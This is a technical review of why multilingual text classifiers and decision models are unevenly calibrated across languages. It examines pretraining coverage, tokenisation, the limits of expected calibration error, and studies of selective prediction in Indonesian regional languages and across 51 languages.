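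The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two labels have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues also tested it on images of random noise. The median factor by which these images had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the theory to inputs in which a single feature grows. Under mild conditions, the network's confidence settles at a fixed level, and several scores that combine many networks or runs have the same weakness.

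The theorem does not apply directly to mBERT and XLM-R. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up the way numerical inputs can. Their attention step, which mixes information between tokens, also isn't piecewise linear.

These encoders also apply layer normalisation, including after the last layer. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the vector by a positive number beforehand does not change the result. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the normalised vector stays within fixed limits.

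But limited logits can still produce very high confidence. In the base version of XLM-R, a normalised vector has 768 numbers and a length of about 27.7 before the learned scale and offset are applied. If the weights of two labels differed by a vector of length 0.2, the logit gap could reach 5.5, which gives a confidence of 0.996. Multilingual classifiers can therefore be confidently wrong without meeting the conditions of Hein and colleagues' theorem.

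Other evidence suggests that extreme inputs are not the main problem in practice. Pearce and colleagues tested whether softmax scores could separate familiar images from unrelated ones, such as handwritten digits from clothing. Across five classifiers, ROC-AUC averaged 0.88, far better than chance. Unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker features or unusual combinations of them, and both usually lowered confidence. Weaker features may lower confidence less in text encoders, because layer normalisation removes most differences in vector length.

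In the same experiments, 4.2 points of the shortfall from a perfect ROC-AUC were attributed mainly to unfamiliar images falling in high-confidence regions beyond the training data. Another 7.4 points came from feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images get nearly the same final vector. Both problems almost disappeared in image classifiers with broader pretraining.

Feature overlap may be harder to avoid in cross-lingual transfer, because the method depends on it. A classifier trained in English works in Swahili only if the encoder maps Swahili and English reviews with the same meaning to similar vectors. If the encoder misreads a negative Swahili review, the vector may land where positive English reviews normally do. No score computed only from that vector could then reveal the mistake.

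### How a shift can raise or lower confidence

An invented example shows how much the position of the texts matters. Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and the two classes are equally common. Each review's position is its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if it falls on the negative side. As in the toy classifier above, the logit gap is three times the position.

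In English, the positions of positive reviews are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Negative reviews have a mean of −1.5 and the same standard deviation. The log odds that a review is positive are then exactly three times its position, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy and mean confidence are both 93.3%.

In Language D, the encoder shifts all reviews one unit towards the positive side and increases their standard deviation to 1.5. The classifier labels 95.2% of positive reviews correctly, but only 63.1% of negative ones. Overall accuracy drops 14 points to 79.1%. Mean confidence rises to 96.6% on the positive reviews, which have moved away from the boundary, and falls to 89.0% on the negative ones. Overall mean confidence is 92.8%, only half a point below English.

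In Language E, the encoder places the reviews close to the boundary but in compact groups, with means of 0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Accuracy is 89.4%, but mean confidence falls to 79.3%. Confidence on correct answers averages 81%, compared with 95% in English.

| Invented figures | English | Language D | Language E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position of positive reviews | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
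| Mean position of negative reviews | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| Mean confidence | 93.3% | 92.8% | 79.3% |
| Handled share at 0.9 | 79.1% | 77.0% | 28.2% |
| Selective error at 0.9 | 1.6% | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Correct but deferred at 0.9 | 15.5% | 13.2% | 61.4% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier handles nearly as many reviews in Language D as in English, but its error rate on them is nine times the English rate. In Language E, it makes very few errors on the reviews it handles, but it sends 61% of all reviews to a person despite having labelled them correctly. The classifier and its boundary are the same in all three languages.

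A classifier can be highly confident about groups near the boundary if the reviews within them are spread out. If the reviews in Language E were as spread out as those in Language D, accuracy would fall to 63.1% while mean confidence would rise to 89.0%, and many reviews would lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. Underconfidence requires groups that are close to the boundary but still well separated by it.

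Oversized logits would make the classifier more overconfident in Language D. Doubling the logits would raise mean confidence to 96.9% in English and 96.3% in Language D without changing accuracy in either.

Measurements of real models fit both patterns. XLM-R's overconfidence in Swahili resembles Language D, and LLaMA3's low confidence on correct answers in Japanese resembles Language E. But confidence scores alone cannot show that the vectors moved in these ways. A direct test would measure how far the text vectors in each language lie from the boundary, and on which side.

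Jiang and colleagues hypothesise that larger encoders stay better calibrated because they learn better cross-lingual representations, but they leave a fuller theoretical explanation to future work. Possible causes of movement in the vectors, such as scarce pretraining text and poor tokenisation, are a separate question.

### Ambiguous texts and uncertain weights

A classifier can be uncertain because the text is ambiguous or because its training did not determine how to interpret it. Researchers call the first data (or aleatoric) uncertainty and the second model (or epistemic) uncertainty. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) illustrates the difference with the Italian word "canali", which can mean either "canals" or "channels". Data uncertainty arises when there is no context, because even an ideal translation system could not tell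 which is meant. Model uncertainty arises when a system has seen too few examples to learn both meanings, and more training data can reduce it.

A review classifier can face two kinds of uncertainty. "I've never seen anything like it" could be praise or a complaint, so a good classifier should give each label a probability near 0.5. A clearly negative Swahili review is different if the training data was all in English, because many sets of weights might fit the English examples equally well but give different predictions for this review.

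A standard way to separate the two kinds is to run several versions of the classifier and compare their probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the labels. For two labels, it ranges from 0 bits when one label has all the probability to 1 bit when both have 0.5. The decomposition is:

model uncertainty = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of each version's probabilities

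Suppose two versions of the classifier both give the ambiguous review a probability of 0.5 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, as does their average, so model uncertainty is zero. On the Swahili review, one version gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are model uncertainty.

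An ordinary classifier makes one pass with one set of weights. On the Swahili review it would report a confidence of 0.95, with no sign that an equally plausible set of weights gives the opposite answer. One softmax pass therefore captures mainly data uncertainty. Cross-entropy training encourages middling probabilities where similar training texts have different labels, but not for kinds of text that are missing from the training data.

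Pearce and colleagues' image results show that softmax confidence often does fall on unfamiliar inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that it detects them reasonably well when the training data contains little ambiguity. When the data contains a lot, some familiar examples rightly get low confidence, so a low score could mean that an input is either ambiguous or unfamiliar.

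Ulmer and colleagues measured model uncertainty and data uncertainty in text models. In the Finnish sentences they examined word by word, model uncertainty was low and most of the total appeared to be data uncertainty. In Danish, the rank correlation between uncertainty and a model's loss fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets for one fine-tuned BERT model, but only from 0.50 to 0.47 for a simpler network trained from scratch. Because the news and tweets were both in Danish, these results are evidence about domain shift rather than cross-lingual transfer.

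Fine-tuning may make a pretrained model lose features that would have signalled uncertainty. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) makes a related argument about the English encoder RoBERTa. It finds that the pretrained model is well calibrated when predicting hidden words, and argues that fine-tuning the whole model tends to erase the features responsible. If the same happens in multilingual encoders, fine-tuning on labelled English text could remove some of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar text in other languages.

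## How much comes from pretraining coverage, and how much from tokenisation?

The available studies do not separate the effects of pretraining coverage and tokenisation. Calibration error tends to be higher in languages with little pretraining text, but tokenisers also split words in those languages into more pieces, and many of them differ more from English in grammar. For classifiers, the direct evidence is somewhat stronger for pretraining coverage. Research on tokenisation mostly measures accuracy, and the few studies that record confidence usually do so for next-token prediction.

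### Three factors that move together

Ahuja and colleagues checked how closely each language's ECE followed three properties of the language. Pretraining size is the logarithm of the number of tokens in the encoder's pretraining text. Syntactic similarity measures how much a language's grammar has in common with English, using features from a database called URIEL. Subword overlap measures how many tokens the two languages share. To compute it, the study tokenised both languages' Wikipedias and dropped every token that appeared fewer than ten times:

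subword overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

Here V₁ and V₂ are the sets of tokens that remain for English and for the other language. If 40,000 tokens remain for English and 20,000 for Swahili, and 12,000 are in both sets, there are 48,000 distinct tokens and the overlap is 12,000/48,000 = 0.25.

The table shows each factor's correlation with ECE. A value of −1 would mean that ECE falls in a straight line as the factor rises.

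| Encoder | Task | Pretraining size | Syntactic similarity | Subword overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | XNLI | −0.80 | −0.88 | −0.85 |
| XLM-R | XCOPA | −0.85 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
| XLM-R | MARC | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.27 |
| XLM-R | PAWS-X | −0.48 | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| mBERT | XNLI | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.41 |
| mBERT | XNLI without Thai | −0.86 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| mBERT | XCOPA | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
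| mBERT | MARC | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| mBERT | PAWS-X | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.98 |

On XNLI, all three factors correlate strongly with XLM-R's calibration error, and to a similar degree. Pretraining size has the strongest correlation on XCOPA, but on PAWS-X its correlation is much weaker than those of the other two. For mBERT, however, size has a correlation of −0.91 on the same PAWS-X languages. Ahuja and colleagues consider syntactic similarity the most consistent of the three for XLM-R.

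The samples are also very small. XNLI has 15 languages, PAWS-X seven and MARC six. With 15 languages, a correlation of −0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.49 to −0.93, which includes the values for the other two factors. With six languages, the interval around MARC's −0.41 is roughly −0.92 to 0.60, so the MARC result is compatible with a strong effect of pretraining size or with none.

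More languages would help only if the factors varied independently, but languages with a lot of pretraining text, such as French and German, also tend to resemble English and share many tokens with it. Suppose we want to know how well pretraining size predicts ECE on XNLI once subword overlap is known, with the correlations with ECE held at −0.80 for size and −0.85 for overlap. If size and overlap had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the partial correlation between size and ECE would be −0.55. At 0.9 it would be −0.15, and at 0.95 it would be close to zero.

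The way overlap is calculated also makes it depend on the amount of text, because a small Wikipedia has fewer tokens that appear at least ten times. If only 10,000 tokens meet that threshold, the overlap with 40,000 English tokens cannot exceed 0.25, even if all 10,000 are also in the English set. Overlap also doesn't measure how finely a tokeniser splits words. A tokeniser could have a whole token for every common Thai word, and Thai would still share almost no tokens with English. The correlations for overlap are therefore weak evidence about tokenisation.

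### How scarce pretraining text can distort confidence

Pretraining adjusts a token's vector, and the layers that process it, each time the token appears. A word that makes up one in every 10,000 tokens appears 100,000 times in a billion tokens of text, but only 1,000 times in ten million. Rarer words and constructions may hardly appear at all in the smaller corpus. Google partly offset this in mBERT by oversampling small Wikipedias, which reduced the ratio of English to Icelandic text from 1,000:1 to about 100:1.

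The encoder has to infer that Swahili "nzuri" and English "good" have similar meanings from the contexts in which they appear, and it may do so poorly when it has seen little Swahili text. The vector for a Swahili review can then be some distance from the vectors of English reviews with the same meaning.

Such a shift can raise or lower confidence, as in the invented Languages D and E. Scarce pretraining text can therefore explain why confidence becomes less reliable, but not whether it will be too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues found that confidence ranks errors better in languages with more web text, which fits this explanation, but those languages also tend to have better tokenisation.

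### How tokenisation can distort confidence

Tokenisers learn their vocabularies from how often strings occur in text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters or bytes, joins the pair that most often occurs together into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Strings that are common in large languages get their own tokens early, and strings from smaller languages have to share the remaining places. If mBERT's vocabulary of about 110,000 tokens were divided equally among 104 languages, each would get about 1,000.

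The usual measure of splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that a language's fertility is fixed once the vocabulary is chosen, so a user cannot lower it without changing the model. It also cites research in which text with the same meaning took up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how the tokenisers of six large language models split the Ukrainian word відповідальність ("responsibility"). The table gives the splits in simplified transliteration.

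| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 128,000 | vid + povid + al + nist | 4 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | vid + povi + dal + nist | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 200,000 | vid + pov + i + dal + nist | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | vid + pov + id + al + nist | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 128,000 | v + id + pov + i + da + l + ni + st | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 151,000 | v + i + d + pov + i + d + aln + i + st | 9 |

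Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 have vocabularies of the same size, but DeepSeek needs twice as many tokens. Ovcharov attributes such differences to the share of the vocabulary that serves Cyrillic text. Averaged over the six tokenisers, fertility (tokens per word) is 1.23 in English, 2.25 in Polish and 2.66 in Ukrainian. Polish and Ukrainian have similarly complex word forms, so Ovcharov suspects that Ukrainian's fertility is higher because it makes up less of the training text. If so, poor tokenisation results partly from poor coverage.

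Splitting words into pieces can make a text harder to interpret. Some pieces are rare, so their vectors have had little training. Others, such as the single letter "i", appear in thousands of unrelated words, so they carry little meaning and the encoder has to reconstruct the word from the sequence. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with byte tokens in *How Does a Language-Specific Tokenizer Affect LLMs?*, since a byte token can belong to words in several languages depending on the tokens around it. Either problem can move the text's final vector, with the same uncertain effect on confidence as scarce pretraining.

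High fertility also means that less text fits into the model. BERT models accept at most 512 tokens, according to *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), Google's release notes. At the average fertilities above, that is about 416 English words but 192 Ukrainian ones. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older English model, splits Hindi words into 7.5 tokens on average. At that rate, 512 tokens would hold about 68 Hindi words. If a long review opens with praise and ends with the reason for returning the product, a classifier may receive only the praise and assign the wrong label with high confidence. Truncation is unlikely to matter in XNLI, however, because its texts are short.

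In the worst case, the tokeniser cannot represent a word and replaces it with a generic "unknown" token. *What are the limits of cross-lingual dense passage retrieval for low-resource languages?* (2024) describes this problem with mBERT in Khmer, which is written without spaces between words. The tokeniser treated each unbroken stretch of text as one word, could not split it and returned a single unknown token. A newer version of the same library split Khmer text successfully.

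### Why is mBERT so badly calibrated in Thai?

mBERT's ECE in Thai on XNLI is 45.15 points, and leaving Thai out more than doubles the correlation between its ECE and pretraining size. The error has to be mostly overconfidence. With three labels, confidence cannot fall below one third, so underconfidence of 45 points would require an accuracy of at least 78%, and mBERT averages only 56.7% outside English. If it were merely guessing in Thai, its mean confidence would be about 78%.

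The Thai test items alone do not explain mBERT's higher ECE in Thai, because XLM-R's ECE is at most 19 points in any XNLI language. But XLM-R is larger than mBERT and has different pretraining text and a different tokeniser, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences accounts for its lower ECE.

One possible explanation is that the study used a version of mBERT that was not trained on Thai. *Smaller BERT Models* lists two versions from November 2018. The first covers 102 languages but not Thai, and the second adds Thai and Mongolian. ThAIKeras, which made the Thai-only model *BERT-th* in the same period, attributes the omission to the difficulty of dividing Thai into words. The first version also converts text to lower case and removes accent marks. Thai writes its tones and several of its vowels as marks above or below the consonants, so this step could delete part of the text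 before tokenisation.

Ahuja and colleagues call their model "mBERT", which could mean either version. They excluded Quechua and Haitian Creole from XCOPA as missing from pretraining, but kept Thai and assigned it a pretraining size in their correlations. This suggests they believed the model covered Thai, but it isn't conclusive, because mBERT's pretraining did include Haitian Creole.

The tokeniser may also be a cause, even if the study used the newer version. Thai, like Khmer, does not separate words with spaces. If long stretches of Thai became unknown tokens, the encoder would produce almost identical vectors for many different sentence pairs, and the classifier would give them the same label and confidence. Accuracy would be close to chance, and confidence would depend on where those vectors fell relative to the decision boundaries learned from English.

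Poor coverage could produce a similar result without any unknown tokens, if the encoder had seen too little Thai to interpret the pieces. When Ahuja and colleagues continued fine-tuning mBERT on up to 2,500 labelled examples in each language, the highest ECE in any XNLI language fell to 4.3 points. This does not show which explanation is right either, because the model may have learned to interpret Thai or only to assign low confidence to Thai texts it could not tell apart.

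The cause of the 45-point error is therefore still unknown. Knowing the exact model file, the software version, the share of unknown tokens in the Thai test set and the accuracy in Thai would narrow it down considerably.

### Fertility and accuracy

There is much more evidence outside calibration research that high fertility accompanies poor results. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested large language models on AfriMMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy from fertility.

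All 50 lines slope downwards, so accuracy falls as fertility (the number of tokens per word) rises. The slope is statistically significant in 24 cases, and 12 of those remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among these 12, each additional token per word is associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points. The steepest drop is for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where fertility accounts for 48% of the variation between languages. At the other extreme, fertility has almost no relationship with DeepSeek R1's accuracy on general facts.

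The 50 results are not fully independent, because they all use the same small set of languages. Lundin and colleagues also warn that fertility is confounded with the availability of training data, and they do not separate the two. Their figures show that fertility does not set a fixed limit on accuracy. DeepSeek R1 was built from DeepSeek V3 and splits text in the same way, but its average accuracy in the African languages is 67.1%, compared with 54.0% for V3.

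Comparing tokenisers within one language avoids some of the confounding, because the language's grammar and distance from English stay the same. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenisers in 13 XNLI languages. Fertility was one of four tokeniser measures significantly related to accuracy within languages, but only 16 of the 117 correlations between a tokeniser measure and accuracy in one language were significant.

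*Equity with Efficiency* (2026) also found that the benefit of changing tokeniser depends on the task. Switching from ordinary byte-pair encoding to MYTE, a method based on meaningful word parts, raised Thai accuracy on XNLI from 36.4% to 41.0% (chance is 33.3%). On XCOPA, the same switch lowered Thai accuracy from 56.2% to 55.0% and English accuracy by 17 points.

Earlier work also reported gains from better tokenisation. *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning* (2022) trained a tokeniser together with the classifier. The tokeniser split Thai and Swahili into fewer pieces and improved accuracy on sentence pairs. In *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies* (2020), Chung, Garrette and colleagues reported improvements from combining separate vocabularies built for groups of languages.

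These results make it likely that tokenisation has some effect of its own on accuracy. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because a less accurate classifier can still be well calibrated if its confidence falls too. *TokEval* (2026) gives an example from text prediction. More splitting was associated with worse predictions in languages a model was trained on, but in languages outside the training data, tokenisers that fell back on very short pieces gave slightly better predictions. The study describes these predictions as "high-entropy but calibrated", because the models spread probability over many possible continuations instead of confidently choosing a wrong one.

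### A tokeniser experiment that measured confidence

The study by Seo and colleagues addresses this question more directly, because it changed the tokeniser and recorded confidence. They started with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on hardly any Korean, and trained two copies on the same mixture of 90% Korean and 10% English. One copy kept the original tokeniser, and the other used a version with added Korean tokens.

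Extending the tokeniser cut the average length of the Korean test sentences from 325 tokens to 126. The share of tokens that came from text broken into bytes fell from 49% to under 1%. The original tokeniser was the Llama 2 family's, which TinyLlama uses. It split the study's example sentence, which has 13 characters counting the start marker and spaces, into 19 tokens and broke three characters into bytes. The extended tokeniser split the same sentence into eight.

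The models then predicted missing parts of sentences where human annotators had judged that only one answer was possible. Confidence was the largest softmax probability at each step, divided by the model's average confidence in the preceding steps to allow for the difference in vocabulary size. When the target was a whole word, or a character that the original tokeniser had to split, the original model was considerably more confident in its wrong predictions. When the target was a single token for both models, the extended model was more confident.

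The model with better tokenisation was generally less accurate than the original, although the two were nearly equal on the hardest task. Its lower confidence in its errors is therefore not simply a result of better performance, which makes the experiment more relevant to calibration than most tokenisation research.

The study still does not measure a classifier's calibration. Its models chose among tens of thousands of tokens, and it did not compare confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error (ECE). The step-by-step measure may also favour the extended tokeniser. Once a model has predicted the first byte of a Korean character, the remaining bytes may be fairly easy to predict, so confidence can be high across the pieces even if the character is wrong. A classifier makes a single decision about the whole text, so it would not benefit from this.

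### Why hallucination detectors hold up better than answers

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) suggests that a model's internal activations can preserve information about its errors even when it performs badly in a language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues asked four large language models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, then trained small neural networks on the models' activations to classify each answer as correct or incorrect. They measured these detectors by ROC-AUC.

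On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the ROC-AUC of detectors using one type of activation fell only from 0.79 to about 0.70. Bengali and Urdu also had more tokens per byte than English and German, so the detectors still worked on text that the tokenisers split finely.

Datta and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of choices. To answer a question in Urdu, a model has to pick each token from a huge vocabulary that includes many unfamiliar pieces, while a detector always chooses between two labels. The entropy of the probabilities is consistent with this. When one model answered questions about capitals, entropy rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. When a detector classified the same model's answers about countries, entropy rose only from 0.30 to 0.34.

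An ordinary text classifier resembles the detector more than the answering model, since it also chooses from a few labels. But the detector's stable entropy means only that its probabilities are about as concentrated in Urdu as in English, not that they are equally accurate.

The detectors' advantage also depends on how one measures it. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 0.79 to 0.70 removes about 30% of the margin over chance. On multiple-choice humanities questions in Bengali, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the models' accuracy fell from 66% to about 42%, and the detectors' ROC-AUC fell from 0.79 to about 0.62. Both lost roughly 60% of their margin over chance, so the detectors' performance was no more stable than the models' accuracy on this task.

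The detectors above were trained on labelled examples in each test language. Datta and colleagues also trained detectors on English alone, which is closer to zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. On questions about capitals in Urdu, the English-only detectors had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.52, almost the same as guessing, compared with 0.67 for detectors trained on all five languages. The language models, their pretraining and their tokenisers were the same in both cases, so the gain came from the labelled examples. Much of what looks like a failure of coverage or tokenisation in zero-shot transfer may therefore be a failure to learn how correct and incorrect answers differ in the new language.

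### Separating the causes

The case for pretraining coverage is moderate. Ahuja and colleagues found that it correlates with calibration in real classifiers, and scarce text could plausibly shift the vectors. But the correlations are weak on MARC, and grammatical distance from English explains most of the results at least as well. There is good evidence that tokenisation affects accuracy, but the evidence that it affects classifier calibration is weaker and comes mainly from a measure of shared tokens and an experiment on next-token prediction. Neither can be the only source of unequal reliability, since a classifier for African languages with neither pretraining nor a subword tokeniser still has unequal set coverage.

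Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partly separate the effects of pretraining coverage and tokenisation in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. For each language, they found the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes its normal assistant behaviour from role-play, and measured its similarity to the English direction. They then used each language's share of web pages and its fertility together to predict that similarity across 30 languages. Both were significant predictors, with coefficients of 0.49 for web share and −0.43 for fertility. Only web share significantly predicted the length of the direction. This suggests that coverage and tokenisation can contribute separately to a model's internal representations, but the study did not measure calibration, and a regression cannot rule out other differences between the languages.

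A direct test would need to vary pretraining coverage and tokenisation independently. Researchers could pretrain nine small encoders, one for each combination of three amounts of Swahili text (say 30 MB, 300 MB and 3 GB) and three tokenisers that split Swahili words into 1.5, 2.5 or 4 tokens on average. They would build the tokenisers beforehand from a separate body of text, so that changing the pretraining data would not change the vocabulary. The text in all other languages, the vocabulary size and the number of layers would stay the same. Training length would have to be set in bytes of text, because with a fixed number of tokens, the encoders that split words into more tokens would see less Swahili text.

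Each encoder would then get the same fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, repeated with several random seeds, and the same Swahili test. The results should include accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and ROC-AUC, since ECE alone could improve just because a classifier had become uniformly unsure. If ECE fell as the amount of Swahili text increased, with every tokeniser, coverage would have an effect of its own. If ECE fell with lower fertility while the amount of text stayed fixed, tokenisation would have its own effect too. Splitting words into more tokens might also do harm only when text is scarce, which could be detected by testing all nine combinations of tokeniser and text amount.

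Swahili's grammar would be the same throughout, but its distance from English could still influence the size of the effects. A second version of the experiment could replace Swahili with English written in an invented alphabet. The text would keep English grammar and meanings but share no letters with English, so researchers could vary coverage and tokenisation without any grammatical difference.

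A test that takes less compute could use an existing XLM-R classifier. Its tokeniser can produce several valid splits of the same word, so researchers could feed it the same Swahili sentences in progressively smaller pieces and measure how confidence and accuracy change. Pretraining would be the same in every condition. But the encoder would be unfamiliar with the unusual splits, so the test could overstate the harm from a tokeniser that had split words that way throughout pretraining. Running the same test on English would show how much damage unfamiliar splits do in a language with ample pretraining text.

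## What can go wrong when calibration error looks the same in every language?

Most of the studies above found a higher ECE outside English. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models and found little or no increase in ECE in many languages, but the confidence scores were still less useful in those languages. In one, automating the same share of answers let through more errors in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian. In the other, a single confidence threshold sent far more correct answers to human review in other languages than in English.

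### Models that choose among supplied options

Both studies tested decision models, which return a probability for each option of a question instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI introduced the format with its model Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have since released their own. *TypedBench* (2026) explains that these models answer in a single pass and that software can use the output without parsing it. Developers also call them System One models, after the psychological term for fast, automatic thinking.

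A developer sends a decision model a text, a question and a list of options. For a voice assistant, the text might be "wake me at six", the question "What does the user want the assistant to do?" and the options might include "alarm set" and "play music". The model might return 0.97 for "alarm set" and split the remaining 0.03 among the other options. The developer can change the options without retraining because the model receives them with each request, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned classifier has its labels built into its last layer.

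Applications use the largest of these probabilities as they would use softmax confidence. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed how Jev works, but *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) lists several similar models fine-tuned from Qwen language models.

Jev is well calibrated on most tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 37 datasets without worked examples. On the 22 datasets where it chose among options, its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.8 points. The main multilingual exception was AfriXNLI, a version of XNLI in English, French and 16 African languages, where ECE was 16.5 points and accuracy was 64%.

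On the reading test Belebele, Jev's ECE was only 1.5 points, although its accuracy ranged from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. But that ECE pools answers from all 122 language varieties, and only comparing languages separately can show whether calibration holds up.

### Jev in Indonesia's regional languages

*Does System One Transfer?* makes such a comparison with parallel data, in which native speakers translated the same Indonesian sentences into each regional language. The NusaX dataset has 400 test sentences in each of ten regional languages, Indonesian and English, labelled positive, neutral or negative. Two NusaTranslation datasets cover seven regional languages. One has 1,200 test sentences per language labelled positive or negative, and the other has 1,000 per language labelled with one of five emotions. For these two datasets, the reference is Jev's performance on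 the original Indonesian sentences.

The team registered its predictions and analysis code before opening the test data. On confidence, it predicted that ECE would be higher in the regional languages than in Indonesian, as earlier research on multilingual encoders suggested. It also predicted that AURC, the average selective error over all possible handled shares, would be higher in those languages.

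| Regional languages minus Indonesian (95% interval) | NusaX sentiment | NusaTranslation sentiment | NusaTranslation emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, points | −3.6 (−5.4 to −1.8) | −2.0 (−3.7 to −1.0) | +1.0 (−1.3 to +2.4) |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy, points | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.0) | −2.3 (−3.7 to −0.8) | +1.7 (−0.2 to +3.6) |
| AURC | +0.058 (0.035 to 0.066) | +0.039 (0.030 to 0.047) | +0.090 (0.076 to 0.105) |

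The first prediction failed. ECE was lower in the regional languages on both sentiment datasets, and on the emotion dataset the interval for the difference includes zero. Jev's accuracy did fall, by up to 37 points between the Indonesian and Buginese versions of the same NusaX sentences, but its mean confidence fell by roughly the same amount.

These results are stronger evidence that ECE did not rise than that it fell. The paper does not specify whether it pooled the regional languages before computing ECE. If it did, the regional figure for NusaX comes from ten times as many items as the Indonesian one, and measured ECE tends to be lower in larger samples. *TypedBench* accounts for this by comparing each ECE with the value expected from a perfectly calibrated model on a sample of the same size.

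The second prediction held on all three datasets. On NusaX, for example, selective error was 5.8 points higher in the regional languages, averaged over all possible handled shares. The study concludes that Jev's confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in these languages, so a threshold removes fewer errors per deferred answer.

AURC alone cannot establish either conclusion, because it also rises when accuracy falls. Suppose a hypothetical classifier gives every answer one of two scores. In both Language F and Language G, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones get the higher score, so the scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The languages differ in accuracy, but within each language, each score equals the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

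| Invented figures | Language F | Language G |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Answers with the higher score | 71% | 65% |
| Higher score | 0.958 | 0.923 |
| Lower score | 0.586 | 0.429 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AURC | 0.060 | 0.112 |

The ten-point difference in accuracy raises AURC by 0.052, nearly as much as the rise on NusaX, without any loss of ranking ability. Deferring the lower-scoring answers even removes more errors per deferral in Language G, where 20 of every 35 deferred answers are wrong, than in Language F, where 12 of every 29 are wrong.

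ROC-AUC would show how much of Jev's higher AURC comes from poorer ranking. The paper does not report it, but the team has released all its predictions, so others could compute it. Some loss of ranking ability is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues found a lower ROC-AUC outside English in all eight language models they tested. Whatever the cause, a company that automated, say, the most confident 70% of answers in every language should expect more errors in the regional languages than in Indonesian, and ECE would not reveal this difference.

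The study covers only sentiment and emotion, and translated sentences may be closer to Indonesian than what people write spontaneously in these languages. Its results apply to a single dated version of Jev.

### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues examined which answers reach a fixed confidence threshold. They randomly selected 1,000 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE test data and sent each one in 51 languages to three decision models: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. The models had to choose the user's intent from 59 options. The question and options were always in English, as they might be if a developer wrote them once for all users. An answer counted as handled if its confidence was at least 0.9. The researchers fixed the sample, models, threshold and main measure in a written plan before sending the requests.

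A simple comparison of handled shares would be hard to interpret. If a model makes more mistakes in Swahili, it should defer more Swahili requests. The main measure therefore includes only items that the model answers correctly in both English and the other language:

paired gap = share of these items handled in English − share of these items handled in the other language

For example, gpt-6-luna correctly answered the request for the time from the first section in all three languages, but its confidence cleared the threshold only in English. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. The item therefore adds one to the English count in both comparisons and nothing to the Swahili or Javanese count.

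Suppose 600 items are correct in both English and Swahili. If the application handles 180 of them only in English and 30 only in Swahili, the paired gap is (180 − 30)/600, or 25 points. gpt-6-luna's actual gap is 25 points for Swahili, 37 for Javanese, and only 2 each for Japanese and Russian.

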